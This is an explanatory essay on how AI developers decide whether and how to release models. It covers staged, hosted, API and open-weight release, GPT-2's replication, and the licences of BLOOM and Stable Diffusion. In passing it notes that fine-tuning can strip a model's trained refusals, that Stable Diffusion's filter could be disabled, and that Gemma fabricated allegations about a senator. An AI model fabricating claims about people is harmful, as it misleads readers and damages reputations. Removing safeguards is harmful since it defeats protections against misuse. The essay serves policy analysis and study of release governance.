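# How AI developers of different sizes decide whether and how to release models

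## What a release decision involves and what it costs

An artificial intelligence model is a program that gets its behaviour from training on data. The release decision is the developer's choice, once training ends, of who may use the model, in what form, when, and on what conditions. Large laboratories such as OpenAI and Google make this decision with safety teams, paid testers and their own servers. Universities, non-profits, volunteer groups and young companies also make it. Many of them are small developers, meaning that they lack the money, computing power or staff to run their own full programme of dangerous-capability tests and monitoring. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman found no overarching standard for responsible release and no body in a position to set one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes governance of how, when and whether to publish powerful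 models as still lagging behind capabilities.

Suppose five people have trained a language model, which reads and writes text, and must decide by Friday what to publish. One of them wants to put every file online. Another wants to offer the model through a website that the team can switch off if something goes wrong. The team has no lawyer and some cloud credit left over from training.

### What there is to publish

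The most valuable file holds the weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has them can run and change the model. The team also has its training data, the code that ran the training, some documentation, and the results of any tests it ran. Solaiman sorts this material by what outsiders can do with it. Access to the model lets them run and probe it. Data, documentation and test results help them judge its risks, but developers tend to withhold these because of concerns about intellectual property, consent or privacy. Training code, configuration settings and a technical paper help them rebuild the model, so developers have competition and misuse as further reasons to withhold material.

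An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its data and code are public. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and documentation. People often call both kinds "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers "open-weight" more accurate for most public releases, because their developers don't release the training code and data. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), an account of work on a fully open search system, notes that an organisation with only the weights can train the model further but cannot rebuild it from a different mixture of data, change the original training objective or try another architecture. If the original developer stops publishing, that organisation may have no way to build a successor.

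Sources disagree about what counts as "fully open". Solaiman puts BLOOM, a multilingual model from the BigScience research community, in that category, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes it as one step less open because its licence forbids certain uses.

### Six steps from closed to open

Solaiman looked at generative systems announced between 2018 and 2022 and arranged developers' release options in six steps, from closed to open. As a developer moves toward the open end, outsiders can audit and study the system more, but the developer has less control over what happens to it.

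At the closed end, nobody outside the organisation can use the model, and outsiders may not even know that it exists. Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher started this way. The developer can still choose a more open release later, and pays for little beyond keeping the files safe. However, only the people who built the model can look for its faults, and any samples they show the public may be hand-picked. For the team of five, this is the cheapest choice, but their work benefits nobody else.

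Staged release, the next option on the gradient, fits it awkwardly because it is more a timetable than a form of access. The developer releases the model in steps, by model size, user group or form of access, and looks for harm between them. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way in 2019, in four sizes over nine months. The developer can decline to take the next step, but cannot undo an earlier one that made the model available for download. Most of the cost is people's time. Solaiman expects substantial research between stages to take at least several weeks, and sometimes years, so the team would need someone to keep working on the model long after the first release.

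With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's servers and people use it through a website or an app, as with the image generator Midjourney. The developer can log requests, block an account, add a filter, replace the model with a repaired version without asking anyone, or shut the service down. Meta, for example, withdrew the public demonstration of Galactica, a language model for scientific text, within three days, after members of the public had pointed to risks such as disinformation. The developer has to pay for servers for as long as the service runs, and for staff to answer users and read the logs. Hosted access is of little use to researchers, since they can only enter inputs and see the outputs.

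A programming interface, or API, also keeps the model on the developer's servers but lets other people's software send it requests. The developer can still monitor use, patch the model and revoke access. It can also limit how fast each customer uses the model, commonly by setting an allowance that requests use up and that refills on a schedule. Some APIs let customers fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own examples. An API is more work for the developer because businesses that build on it need it to stay up, access keys leak, and attackers can flood the service with requests. An API can also reveal more than the developer intended. Researchers used a testing tool from the volunteer group EleutherAI to work out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models through the API.

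A downloadable model runs on the user's own machine, so the developer cannot see what anyone does with a copy. The developer can ask people to identify themselves before they download, though an approved user can pass the file on. It can also stop distributing the file, publish a corrected version and hope that people switch, or go to court over a breach of the licence. It pays for storage and any user support it chooses to offer.

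In the most open kind of release, the developer publishes the data, code and documentation along with the weights. EleutherAI did this with its language models GPT-J and GPT-Neo and with the Pile, its training dataset. The developer has no more control than it would after releasing the weights alone, and Solaiman's definition of this step excludes gated access. The extra work includes tidying code, writing documentation, and checking that the team has the right to publish the data. Storage is a smaller burden. The Pile takes up 1,346 gigabytes, which *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) describes as relatively accessible to host.

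### Why nobody can recall published weights

The sharpest break in the sequence is between offering a model through an API and letting people download it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal to match access to a model's capability, lists what a host can do: monitor usage, limit rates, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, and discontinue the model. Nearly all of these depend on requests passing through the host's machines. A downloaded copy sends no requests to the developer, and its holder can copy it again, so the developer can do none of these things for that copy or any copy made from it.

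People who run their own copy of a model can also remove its safeguards. The filter in front of a hosted model is separate software, so they can leave it out. Refusals that the developer trained into the model are stored in the weights, and further training can undo them, sometimes by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, cites research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets weakened a model's safety training.

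Flaws are also harder to fix after an open release. A host that finds a flaw can fix it once for all users. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) notes that open release has no "undo" function. The developer can publish a patched version but cannot make anyone install it, and anyone exploiting the flaw has good reason not to.

In 2024, Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a toxicity test that the company required. By then, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, two public hosting sites. Although Microsoft is a large developer and required the test, it could not undo the release.

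In late 2025, Google withdrew Gemma, its family of open-weight models, from its web tool AI Studio after reports that the model had fabricated allegations about US senator Marsha Blackburn. According to Outlook Business, in *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio*, Google said that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, which it had not intended, and kept the API open. Senator Blackburn's office (2025), in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire*, objected that developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of other applications. That count comes from a party to the dispute, but her technical point is sound, since Google could not remove Gemma from applications it didn't control.

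Removing a file from the big hosting sites is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but a motivated user needs only one surviving copy.

A developer can't offer the benefits of downloadable weights without giving up control over their use. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), following earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues, lists five properties of downloadable weights: broader access, easier customisation, local use, no way to rescind access, and no way to monitor or moderate use. The first three are why people want the weights. The last two also follow from users holding the weights themselves.

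Tse and colleagues stress that a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. Based on this asymmetry alone, a team that is still unsure should wait. How much the asymmetry matters depends on marginal risk, which is the risk a release would add beyond that from existing models and other sources, so it may matter very little for a weak model.

### Available and accessible

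The gradient describes what a developer makes available. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman et al.) argues that availability is a poor predictor of who uses a model, and distinguishes availability from accessibility, which depends on three variables.

One consideration is what researchers call resourcing, the hardware and money a person needs to run the model. Few people can run Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's open-weight model with 405 billion weights, though anyone may download it. Even at reduced numerical precision, it needs eight of Nvidia's H100 processors, which cost about $200,000, excluding servers. At its original precision and with the longest inputs it accepts, it needs twelve, which cost about $300,000.

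Technical usability, the second variable, covers interfaces, APIs and the skill a system requires. In a May 2025 talk, *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman asked the audience who had used a language model through a text box and who had hosted one themselves with Python code. Far fewer had hosted one. Almost anyone can use ChatGPT although its weights are closed, including people with bad intentions. Solaiman gives the example of the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025 after using ChatGPT in his planning. Solaiman attributes this to the ease of the interface, not the model behind it.

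The third is utility, or whether the model does what a given person needs. This depends on the languages it handles, the length of text it accepts, and the quality of its documentation. A model that works well in a rarely served language becomes more accessible to that language's speakers, but also harder to supervise, because meaningful monitoring in such languages is difficult.

Whether a model's weights are open or closed does not determine how widely it is used. But being hard to use is not a reliable safeguard, because other people can make a model easier to use. In the comparison by Solaiman and colleagues, Meta offered no API for Llama 3.1, but other companies did, at around $5 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one). People can also halve the memory a model needs by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. Small models are accessible from the start. One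 version of DeepSeek's R1, with 8 billion weights, runs on a personal computer. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because those models cost so much to run. A model from a five-person team would have no such barrier, although it would probably be far less capable.

### Four scarce resources

Small developers run short of computing power, specialist staff, money and legal help, and each shortage closes off a different part of the gradient.

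A developer needs computing power to offer a hosted service or an API. A university group may have time on a research cluster but no machine that can serve the public around the clock. Renting is possible but expensive. Solaiman and colleagues priced the cheapest suitable offer on Hugging Face for Llama 3.1 405B, at reduced precision, at $1,584 a day, or $578,160 for a year of continuous use. The team of five would need much less. If its model fits on a single processor, a year at the same rate of $8.25 per processor per hour would cost about $72,000. Cheaper hardware or a service that shuts down when idle would lower that figure, while heavy use would raise it.

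Money is a separate constraint from computing power because the timing of payments matters. Buying the eight processors for Llama costs about as much as renting them for four months, leaving aside servers, power and labour, so a developer without the capital to buy them pays more for the same service. A start-up without income may also be unable to afford to withhold its model, since a model that nobody can use brings in no customers and builds no reputation.

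A developer with too few specialist staff cannot run a meaningful staged release, because someone has to do the research between stages. Hosting also requires staff who can adjust the filters to block abuse without driving users away, and without them the developer cannot make effective use of its power to intervene. Solaiman adds that understanding a system's effects takes expertise from many disciplines, which a single organisation rarely has.

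A lack of legal help matters most for the most open releases and for custom licences. A team that cannot establish whether its training data contains copyrighted or personal material takes a risk by publishing that data. If a licence forbids certain uses, the model's owner has to enforce it, which Solaiman notes can take a great deal of time and money. A hosted service also needs legal work on its terms of use and on the privacy of what users type in.

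A team facing all four shortages still has two options. It can keep the model closed, or it can upload the weights under a standard licence and leave out the data. Uploading is cheap, and storage pricing favours publishing. Hugging Face's *Storage limits* promises free space for public files, while private files are billed above a free tier. The company's *Team & Enterprise plans* sets that tier at 100 gigabytes for free accounts. Extra public space starts at $12 per terabyte a month, according to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026), and one terabyte would hold Llama 3.1 405B, which takes up roughly 810 gigabytes at its original precision. Running the model, even at reduced precision, costs some $48,000 a month, about four thousand times as much.

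Hosting a model is a continuing expense, but it gives the developer the most control over how the model is used. A developer who uploads the weights instead pays almost nothing and permanently loses that control. Tight budgets therefore favor the less reversible choice, and this pressure is strongest for the developers who can least afford to test a model beforehand.

This argument is inferred from prices, and actual releases could contradict it. Another company may host the model, or paying customers may cover the cost of the servers. Belief in openness may also explain more than cost does. In Solaiman's survey, the most open systems came mostly from smaller organisations founded to be open, which might have published everything on any budget. Meta and OpenAI have both released weights despite having plenty of servers. Solaiman and colleagues observe that developers rarely if ever publish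 how they reached a release decision, so there is little evidence about their motives. The best support for the argument would be a small developer that wanted to keep control of its model by hosting it but gave up that control because of the cost. The argument would be much weaker if developers with similar budgets chose differently according to their beliefs about openness.

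## GPT-2 in 2019: a staged release and the students who reproduced the model

In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse. Three students tried to reproduce the model while OpenAI was still withholding the full version. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, decided to keep his copy private. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, put theirs online. All three trained their models on computers that Google lent them for free, so cost does not explain their different choices.

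### Four sizes in nine months

GPT-2 continues a prompt by repeatedly predicting the next word, and it can produce several coherent paragraphs this way. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. It announced the model on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, and said it was withholding the full version because of concern about malicious uses such as misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and fake posts on social media. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce its results, but said its release strategy would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

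| 2019 | Weights in the model | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs of the larger models and a simple detector to compare others against |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release and a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector |

Texts from early 2019 list the two smallest GPT-2 models as having 117 million and 345 million parameters. OpenAI had miscounted, according to its notes reproduced in *GPT2-1.5b LLM*.

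Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported a largely negative reaction to the decision among language researchers, some of whom thought that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. Others considered the decision a smart precaution, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). The digital-rights group EFF took no side on whether to withhold the model, but objected that OpenAI was hinting at dangers without giving evidence for them.

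### What OpenAI did between releases

OpenAI gave four research organisations access to the unreleased model. Cornell University studied whether people believe machine-written text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon tested the model for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied how easily software can detect text from versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned on a particular subject.

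In one group of readers in a Cornell study, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked some of the samples from the model's output, as a disinformation campaign would, so the 72% partly reflects human selection. Cornell later asked people to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of GPT-2 on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model.

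That is a judgement of marginal risk, measured against a model that OpenAI itself had released in August. The full version scored 0.19 points higher than the August model, but 0.84 points higher than the May model. A developer that always compares the next stage with the last one can find every increase small, even when the total is large.

Researchers at Middlebury fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts and used it to generate propaganda for all four ideologies. This showed that misuse was possible, though not that anyone was attempting it.

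OpenAI had less success with detecting the model's text. In August it estimated that a detector in real use would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time, while existing methods reached the low to mid-90s. The detector it published in November caught about 95% of the full model's text. Suppose a website receives a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and its detector flags 95% of the machine-written posts and 5% of the human ones. It would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written. OpenAI accepted that 95% was too low for a detector working alone and recommended adding human judgement and information about where a text came from.

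OpenAI also looked for misuse of the versions already in circulation. It found people discussing spam and phishing but no strong evidence of either, and added that it could not know of every threat. In August it had warned that a partner's findings or a case of misuse might change its plans for the full model, but neither did. By November other developers had released larger language models. OpenAI said it kept to its schedule so that the field would have a complete staged release to learn from, which meant that protection against misuse was no longer the main purpose of the wait.

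### A student who changed his mind

Leahy was studying computer science at the Technical University of Munich and had taught himself machine learning. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) he says that when he started the project, he had never used Google's specialised chips or the type of network behind GPT-2. Google lent him a cluster of those chips through a programme for researchers that required no formal qualifications or application. He believed the cluster was more powerful than OpenAI's. The training took about a week. He spent about 200 hours on the project and €600 to €800 on the remaining computing.

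By early June he had published a model slightly larger than the one OpenAI had released in May. He promised to publish the full-size copy on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to".

On 6 June he published an essay of about 11,000 words arguing for publishing the model. He thought OpenAI's policy was mistaken and that a public model might push people to become more careful about what they believe online. He distrusted the alternative of relying on automatic detectors, since people who do so only shift their trust from their own judgement to a machine. He asked readers to prove him wrong, and he read every reply. Many of the replies supported him.

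OpenAI contacted him almost at once. Jack Clark and two colleagues spent an hour on a call with him, explaining the model's possible dangers and a little about how governments and intelligence agencies work. He was grateful but still inclined to publish. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, persuaded him not to. Shlegeris argued that someone would eventually build a model that really was dangerous, and that by then researchers needed to be used to waiting when a colleague raised a safety concern. Publishing first already helps researchers' careers and companies' market share, and if people ignore or ridicule those who delay, everyone will learn to publish quickly.

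On 13 June, a week after the essay, Leahy announced in a post called *The Hacker Learns to Trust* that he would not release the model. He still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2 itself.

Leahy had also learned that his copy was poor. His *Addendum* (2019) gives results on three standard tests, which he obtained with OpenAI's help. The results are measured in perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, while Leahy's model scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. He had assumed that equal hardware and similar code would give an equal model, and his own tests were misleading because he had let training text leak into the test data. He now doubted that his copy was even as dangerous as OpenAI's smallest version.

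Leahy admitted that this tempted him to publish, but he gave two reasons for holding back. Someone could use his weights as a starting point and save much of the cost of training a better model, and releasing them would undercut his argument about norms. He described the decision as mostly symbolic, which seems right, because he withheld very little that could hurt anyone. His restraint is therefore poor evidence that withholding prevents harm, though it is better evidence that a week of open argument can change a developer's decision.

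### Two students who published

Two students, Gokaslan and Cohen, and their colleagues released a copy of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights between OpenAI's August and November releases (*OpenGPT-2*). The students had no earlier experience with language models. They adapted the training code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and kept most of its settings. For training text, they collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to, as OpenAI had done. On most test datasets their model's perplexity was close to GPT-2's. Anyone could download the weights or generate text in a browser.

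They estimated that training cost about $50,000 at market prices, though the same Google programme had donated the computing. Slower hardware would have been cheaper.

Gokaslan and Cohen argued that OpenAI's delay could protect people only if GPT-2 was hard to copy. Since they had copied it as newcomers, they reasoned that many others could too, and that some already had. They also argued that a public copy would help defenders, because large models were the best available tool for recognising machine-written text. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2* quotes Cohen as saying that publication would let everyone discuss security and let researchers prepare for abuse. AVID's *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, treats the Brown copy as proof that a bad actor with enough skill and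 computing power could have done the same.

### Grover and the case for arming the defenders

The claim about defence came from the team behind Grover, a model built to write fake news articles so that the team could study how to detect them. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues found that the best existing detectors could tell Grover's articles from human ones with 73% accuracy, while a detector built from Grover reached 92%. They concluded that developers should publish strong generators.

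In May 2019 the team withheld the largest version of its model but offered the public a web demonstration. It then shared that version with researchers who asked. Some months later, after others had released large models, the team saw little harm in publishing the rest.

The gain from 73% to 92% is a good reason to give the generator to people who build detectors, but a weaker reason to give it to everyone, since forgers would get it too. OpenAI found that fine-tuning a language model makes its text harder to detect, and a forger who has the weights can fine-tune the model. Zellers and his colleagues' first arrangement, which limited the largest model to researchers, would have provided much of the defensive benefit, as long as someone could tell researchers from forgers.

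### Did the copies defeat the delay?

According to the argument from replication, one laboratory's restraint fails once others can build the same model. This is plausible because each additional group with a copy raises the chance that someone publishes it. If *n* groups have a copy and each independently publishes with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With six groups and a one-in-five chance for each, the chance is about 74%, even though each group will probably hold back. In *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) describe a related "defector problem", in which some researchers may ignore an agreement to withhold and gain an advantage over those who keep it.

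On the bare facts, the argument won. OpenAI planned to release the full model last, and two students got there first.

But the groups were not deciding independently. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and none had published a full-size model. Hugging Face, then a young company, had decided against releasing a large version. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, published only a 345-million-weight version of its text generator and pointed out that this matched the size of the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. OpenAI's example seems to have made each group less likely to publish a full-size model, at least for some months, though commercial caution could also explain some of their restraint.

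Copying GPT-2 was also harder than the Brown team's subtitle, "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too", suggests. Leahy had the same hardware or better and produced a much worse model. Gokaslan and Cohen succeeded with Grover's code, so the Grover team's openness made it easier to get around OpenAI's restraint. Publishing the model also made it available to people who could not have trained one. A spammer with no knowledge of machine learning could do nothing with OpenAI's paper, but could use the Brown model in a browser. The students published because they considered the difficulty of training a model a weak obstacle, but publishing removed that obstacle for everyone.

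Ovadya and Whittlestone use the term "access ratchet" to explain why delay can be useful. A capability moves from a paper to working code to a product that anyone can use, and it rarely moves back. Slowing that movement can therefore help, even without stopping it, as long as people use the time to prepare. During GPT-2's nine-month staged release, researchers produced the credibility studies, the propaganda experiment and a better detector. A few partners needed access to the model and enough time to finish most of that work. Whether the public also had to wait depends on how much harm an earlier release would have done.

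The Brown model, a copy of roughly GPT-2's strength, was public for part of the autumn, and in November OpenAI still reported no strong evidence of misuse. Withholding GPT-2 for those last months therefore probably prevented little misuse. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI could have missed misuse and criminals had only a few months to adopt a new tool. It also does not cover February to August, when no full-size copy was public.

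The replication argument held for GPT-2 in the last months of its staged release, but the episode doesn't prove it as a general rule. How long a developer can keep a model from outsiders depends on how much it costs them to reproduce it. When OpenAI announced the much larger GPT-3 in 2020, it offered hosted access instead of releasing the model in stages by size. Training a model of that scale cost millions of dollars, and outsiders could not get the weights of a comparable one until 2022. In 2026 some developers still stage releases, but by group of users rather than by model size, as with Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra. Leahy went on to found the volunteer group EleutherAI, which began as a pandemic hobby project, according to the Open Source Initiative's *When hackers take on AI*.

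### Improvised advice and a proposal for something better

OpenAI made its decision with policy staff and four outside partners, while Leahy had only a blog, a deadline he had set himself and whoever chose to write to him. No committee reviewed his plan. University review boards exist to protect human subjects, and publishing weights involves none. Google supplied the computing for both student projects and could have asked about their release plans as a condition, but neither account mentions that it did.

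The students had no data of their own on misuse either. Leahy had not measured his model properly when he announced its release, and he relied on OpenAI, whose policy he was challenging, to find out how good it was. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result, but Leahy accepted it even though it was unwelcome. Nobody was obliged to answer either project. OpenAI's staff spent an hour with Leahy, while Gokaslan and Cohen tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers with questions about the model and its evaluation and received no reply.

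The Grover team had to decide which strangers were real researchers. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe the usual method as ad hoc, error-prone Googling. In *Why We Released Grover* (Zellers, 2019), Rowan Zellers, then a PhD student, suggested sharing the decision about release. A team would upload a potentially dangerous model to a repository such as OpenReview, where scientists comment on each other's papers. Others would study the code of a smaller version, and reviewers would vote on whether to publish the full weights. Zellers acknowledged that this rough proposal had serious unsolved problems.

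Ovadya and Whittlestone proposed a fuller set of institutions: a shared rubric for choosing among release options, a procedure for applying it to each case, training for researchers, and organisations to run these and decide who gets access. The options covered what to release, when, and to whom. For instance, a developer might withhold a model until someone else publishes an equivalent, which is close to what the Grover team eventually did.

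They borrowed from established fields. Biologists sort microorganisms into risk groups and handle each higher group more strictly. Review boards for human research exempt minimal-risk studies, fast-track those with slightly more risk and examine the others in full. Computer-security researchers give a software maker time to fix a flaw before they publicise it. That practice carries over only in part, because nobody can remotely fix a model that has been downloaded.

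Their most useful suggestion for someone in Leahy's position was expert review on request, possibly paid for by funders, because individual researchers often lack the knowledge to judge a hazard. A reviewer who began by testing Leahy's copy of the model would have found within days that it was weak. Reviewers could also have answered the Brown students' questions and told them what OpenAI's partners were finding.

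Advice would not have been binding, though, and Gokaslan and Cohen, who had a considered argument for publishing, might have gone ahead anyway. Ovadya and Whittlestone did not claim to have solved this problem, and they had not examined whether the practices they borrowed do more good than harm in the fields those practices came from. They also expected some gain in openness, because organisations were already withholding work on their own authority and might share more of it under a trusted procedure.

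## BLOOM and Stable Diffusion in 2022: licences in place of access control

In 2022 two groups of developers let people download their models' weights but tried to restrict how they used them. They did this through a use-restricted licence, which permits copying but forbids a list of uses. BigScience, a research collaboration staffed mostly by volunteers, released its language model BLOOM under such a licence in July. The company Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion under one in August.

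*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) had already proposed that developers write limits on use into a licence, making responsible use legally enforceable. Small teams had a particular reason to want such licences. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* that a team that could not afford to write its own legal agreement often had to choose between publishing with no restrictions and not publishing at all.

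### How BigScience made decisions

BigScience grew out of talks between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and the two French organisations behind Jean Zay, a public supercomputer. Companies were training most very large language models in private, without oversight from the wider research community. A public grant of time on Jean Zay let people outside those companies build a model of similar size. That model, BLOOM, has 176 billion weights and covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. According to *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022), more than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered with the project. In a later count, the organisers could trace contributions to the published work from 365 people.

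The participants split into 30 working groups, on subjects from engineering to law. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) report in *BigScience* that the groups decided by consensus. Before moving on, a group addressed the concerns of everyone who was affected by a decision or had relevant expertise. This was slow, and the supercomputer was available only for a fixed period. When a deadline came too close, Hugging Face often put its own resources into the problem. Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have achieved as much without those resources, so the volunteers' consensus depended partly on a company's support.

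The participants also wrote an ethical charter. It names five values as ends in themselves (inclusivity, diversity, reproducibility, openness and responsibility) and four as means to them (accessibility, transparency, interdisciplinarity and multilingualism). They debated drafts in meetings and in writing, then adopted the final version by questionnaire. The questionnaire let people with no time for ethical debates take part, but it captured less nuance. In the charter, the participants promised to publish the model openly while taking its risks into account. They acknowledged that predicting every use is difficult and referred readers to the licence and the model card, a structured document describing the model and where it fails. This left the people who wrote the licence to decide how to handle risky uses.

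According to *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Talat and colleagues, 2022), the participants first discussed a non-commercial licence for BLOOM. They found it hard to define commercial use, and whether a use was commercial often mattered less to the risk of harm than its other features. For instance, people can use a free tool to harass others, while a paid translation service may hurt nobody. The participants turned to a Responsible AI License, or RAIL, and drew its forbidden uses from the model card, participants' opinions, scientific evidence and the draft of the EU's AI Act. Danish Contractor, a co-author of the 2020 proposal, was among them, which may help to explain the choice. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face invited comments and described the text as the product of several conversations among many participants.

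Thirty legal scholars spent a week studying the international law around language models for BigScience, which was more legal help than most small developers had. But BigScience never became a legal entity, because setting one up would have taken too long. It also had no money for expenses other than computing. Such a group could hardly have run a public service for years and paid people to read its logs.

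### Thirteen forbidden uses

*Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023) reprints the BLOOM licence, which forbids thirteen uses. Seven of them are mostly malicious: breaking the law, exploiting or harming minors, spreading verifiably false information to harm others, spreading personal information that could be used to harm someone, defaming or harassing people, impersonating them, and exploiting a group's vulnerabilities to distort its members' behaviour in a harmful way.

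Four more of the licence's restrictions cover decisions about people. They forbid fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights, discrimination based on social behaviour or personality, discrimination based on legally protected characteristics, and use in justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum, such as predicting who will commit fraud. The last two restrictions forbid giving medical advice and publishing the model's text without saying that a machine wrote it.

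*BigScience BLOOM Responsible AI License (RAIL) 1.0*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, gives BigScience's reasons for the licence's restrictions. Some reflect the model's technical limits, and others reflect ethical and legal concerns. The ban on medical advice fits the first kind, since BLOOM's model card warns that its output can look factual but be wrong. No clause mentions weapons or hacking, which are the main concerns in many later release decisions, so only the general ban on breaking the law would cover them.

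The list also forbids some harmless work. One researcher objected on the feedback page that the clause about labelling machine-written text affected the whole field of linguistic steganography. This field hides messages in ordinary-looking prose, and labelling that prose as machine-written would defeat the purpose.

### Stable Diffusion leaks before its release

Stable Diffusion turns a written description into a picture. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* says that Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach of a research group at LMU Munich led the work, building on their earlier research. Stability AI trained the model on its cluster of 4,000 Nvidia A100 processors, and its researchers also contributed. The volunteer groups EleutherAI and LAION helped. The training images came from a LAION collection, filtered using a program's ratings of how "beautiful" they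 were.

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to one group of users at a time. More than 10,000 testers used a version on the company's servers and made 1.7 million images a day. Researchers could request the weights, which Hugging Face hosted. The company planned to release the model to the public soon after.

According to Solaiman, the weights leaked twelve days after the first hosted release. The testers had only hosted access, so the most likely source is someone who had received a copy from the developers. Users of the anonymous forum 4chan then made pornographic fakes of celebrities, according to the AI Incident Database entry *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn*. The entry gives the date as 17 August and relies on a single report.

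*Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (Willison, 2022) dates the public release to 22 August. Stability AI had already planned the release, so the leak probably shortened its control over the weights by only days. If the company had been using the research stage to decide whether to publish at all, the weights would have become public before it could decide.

Stability AI announced two safeguards in *Stable Diffusion Public Release*. The first was the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, which allows commercial use and makes users responsible for using the model ethically and legally. The second was a classifier that removes unwanted images and was on by default. Users could adjust its settings, and ActuIA reported that they could also disable it.

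Unlike BigScience, Stability AI could have hosted its model instead of publishing the weights. It was already serving Stable Diffusion to thousands of people and offered it to the public through a website, DreamStudio. Its next announcement after the release was that it had raised $101 million. Its stated aim was to democratise image generation, and publishing a model that ran on a home graphics card suited that aim. The case is evidence against any general claim that developers publish weights because they can't afford to host their models.

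### How a RAIL licence works

A RAIL licence is one that forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to impose at least the same restrictions, according to Responsible AI Licenses' *From RAIL to Open RAIL*. The "Open" in OpenRAIL means that people may otherwise use and share the model freely. According to Responsible AI Licenses' *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, BigScience added the word after many people asked whether BLOOM was open at all, and wrote a general version that any developer could attach to a model.

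That general text (BigScience, 2022) gives users a free and permanent right to copy, change and distribute the model under its copyright and patents, subject to the licence's terms. Suppose a start-up fine-tunes a model under this licence and offers it to a clinic. The start-up may charge for access and write its own contract, but it must include the use restrictions as an enforceable term and give the clinic a copy of the licence. If the clinic uses the model to interpret medical results, it violates those restrictions, even though it has never dealt with the original developer.

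The duty to pass on the restrictions applies to modified copies of the weights and to new models trained on the original model's output to perform similarly, which the licence also treats as derivatives. Hosting counts as distribution, so the terms also apply to a company that offers access through an API. The accompanying code is exempt from this duty, and the licence doesn't cover the training data.

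In one clause, the developer reserves the right to restrict use remotely and to update the model electronically, much as a company hosting the model could. The clause also requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. Once users have downloaded the weights, the clause depends on their cooperation.

### Who could sue, and at what cost

The party that grants the licence can claim that a user broke it. For BLOOM, that party is "the participants of BigScience" (BigScience, 2022), hundreds of people in dozens of countries with no organisation that can act for them in court. The licence defines the licensor as the copyright owner or someone the owner has authorised, so a claimant would first have to show that it owned rights in the weights or had permission from whoever did. Stable Diffusion raises a similar question because a university group and two companies worked on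 it. The victim of a fake image is normally not a party to the licence and would have to rely on ordinary law.

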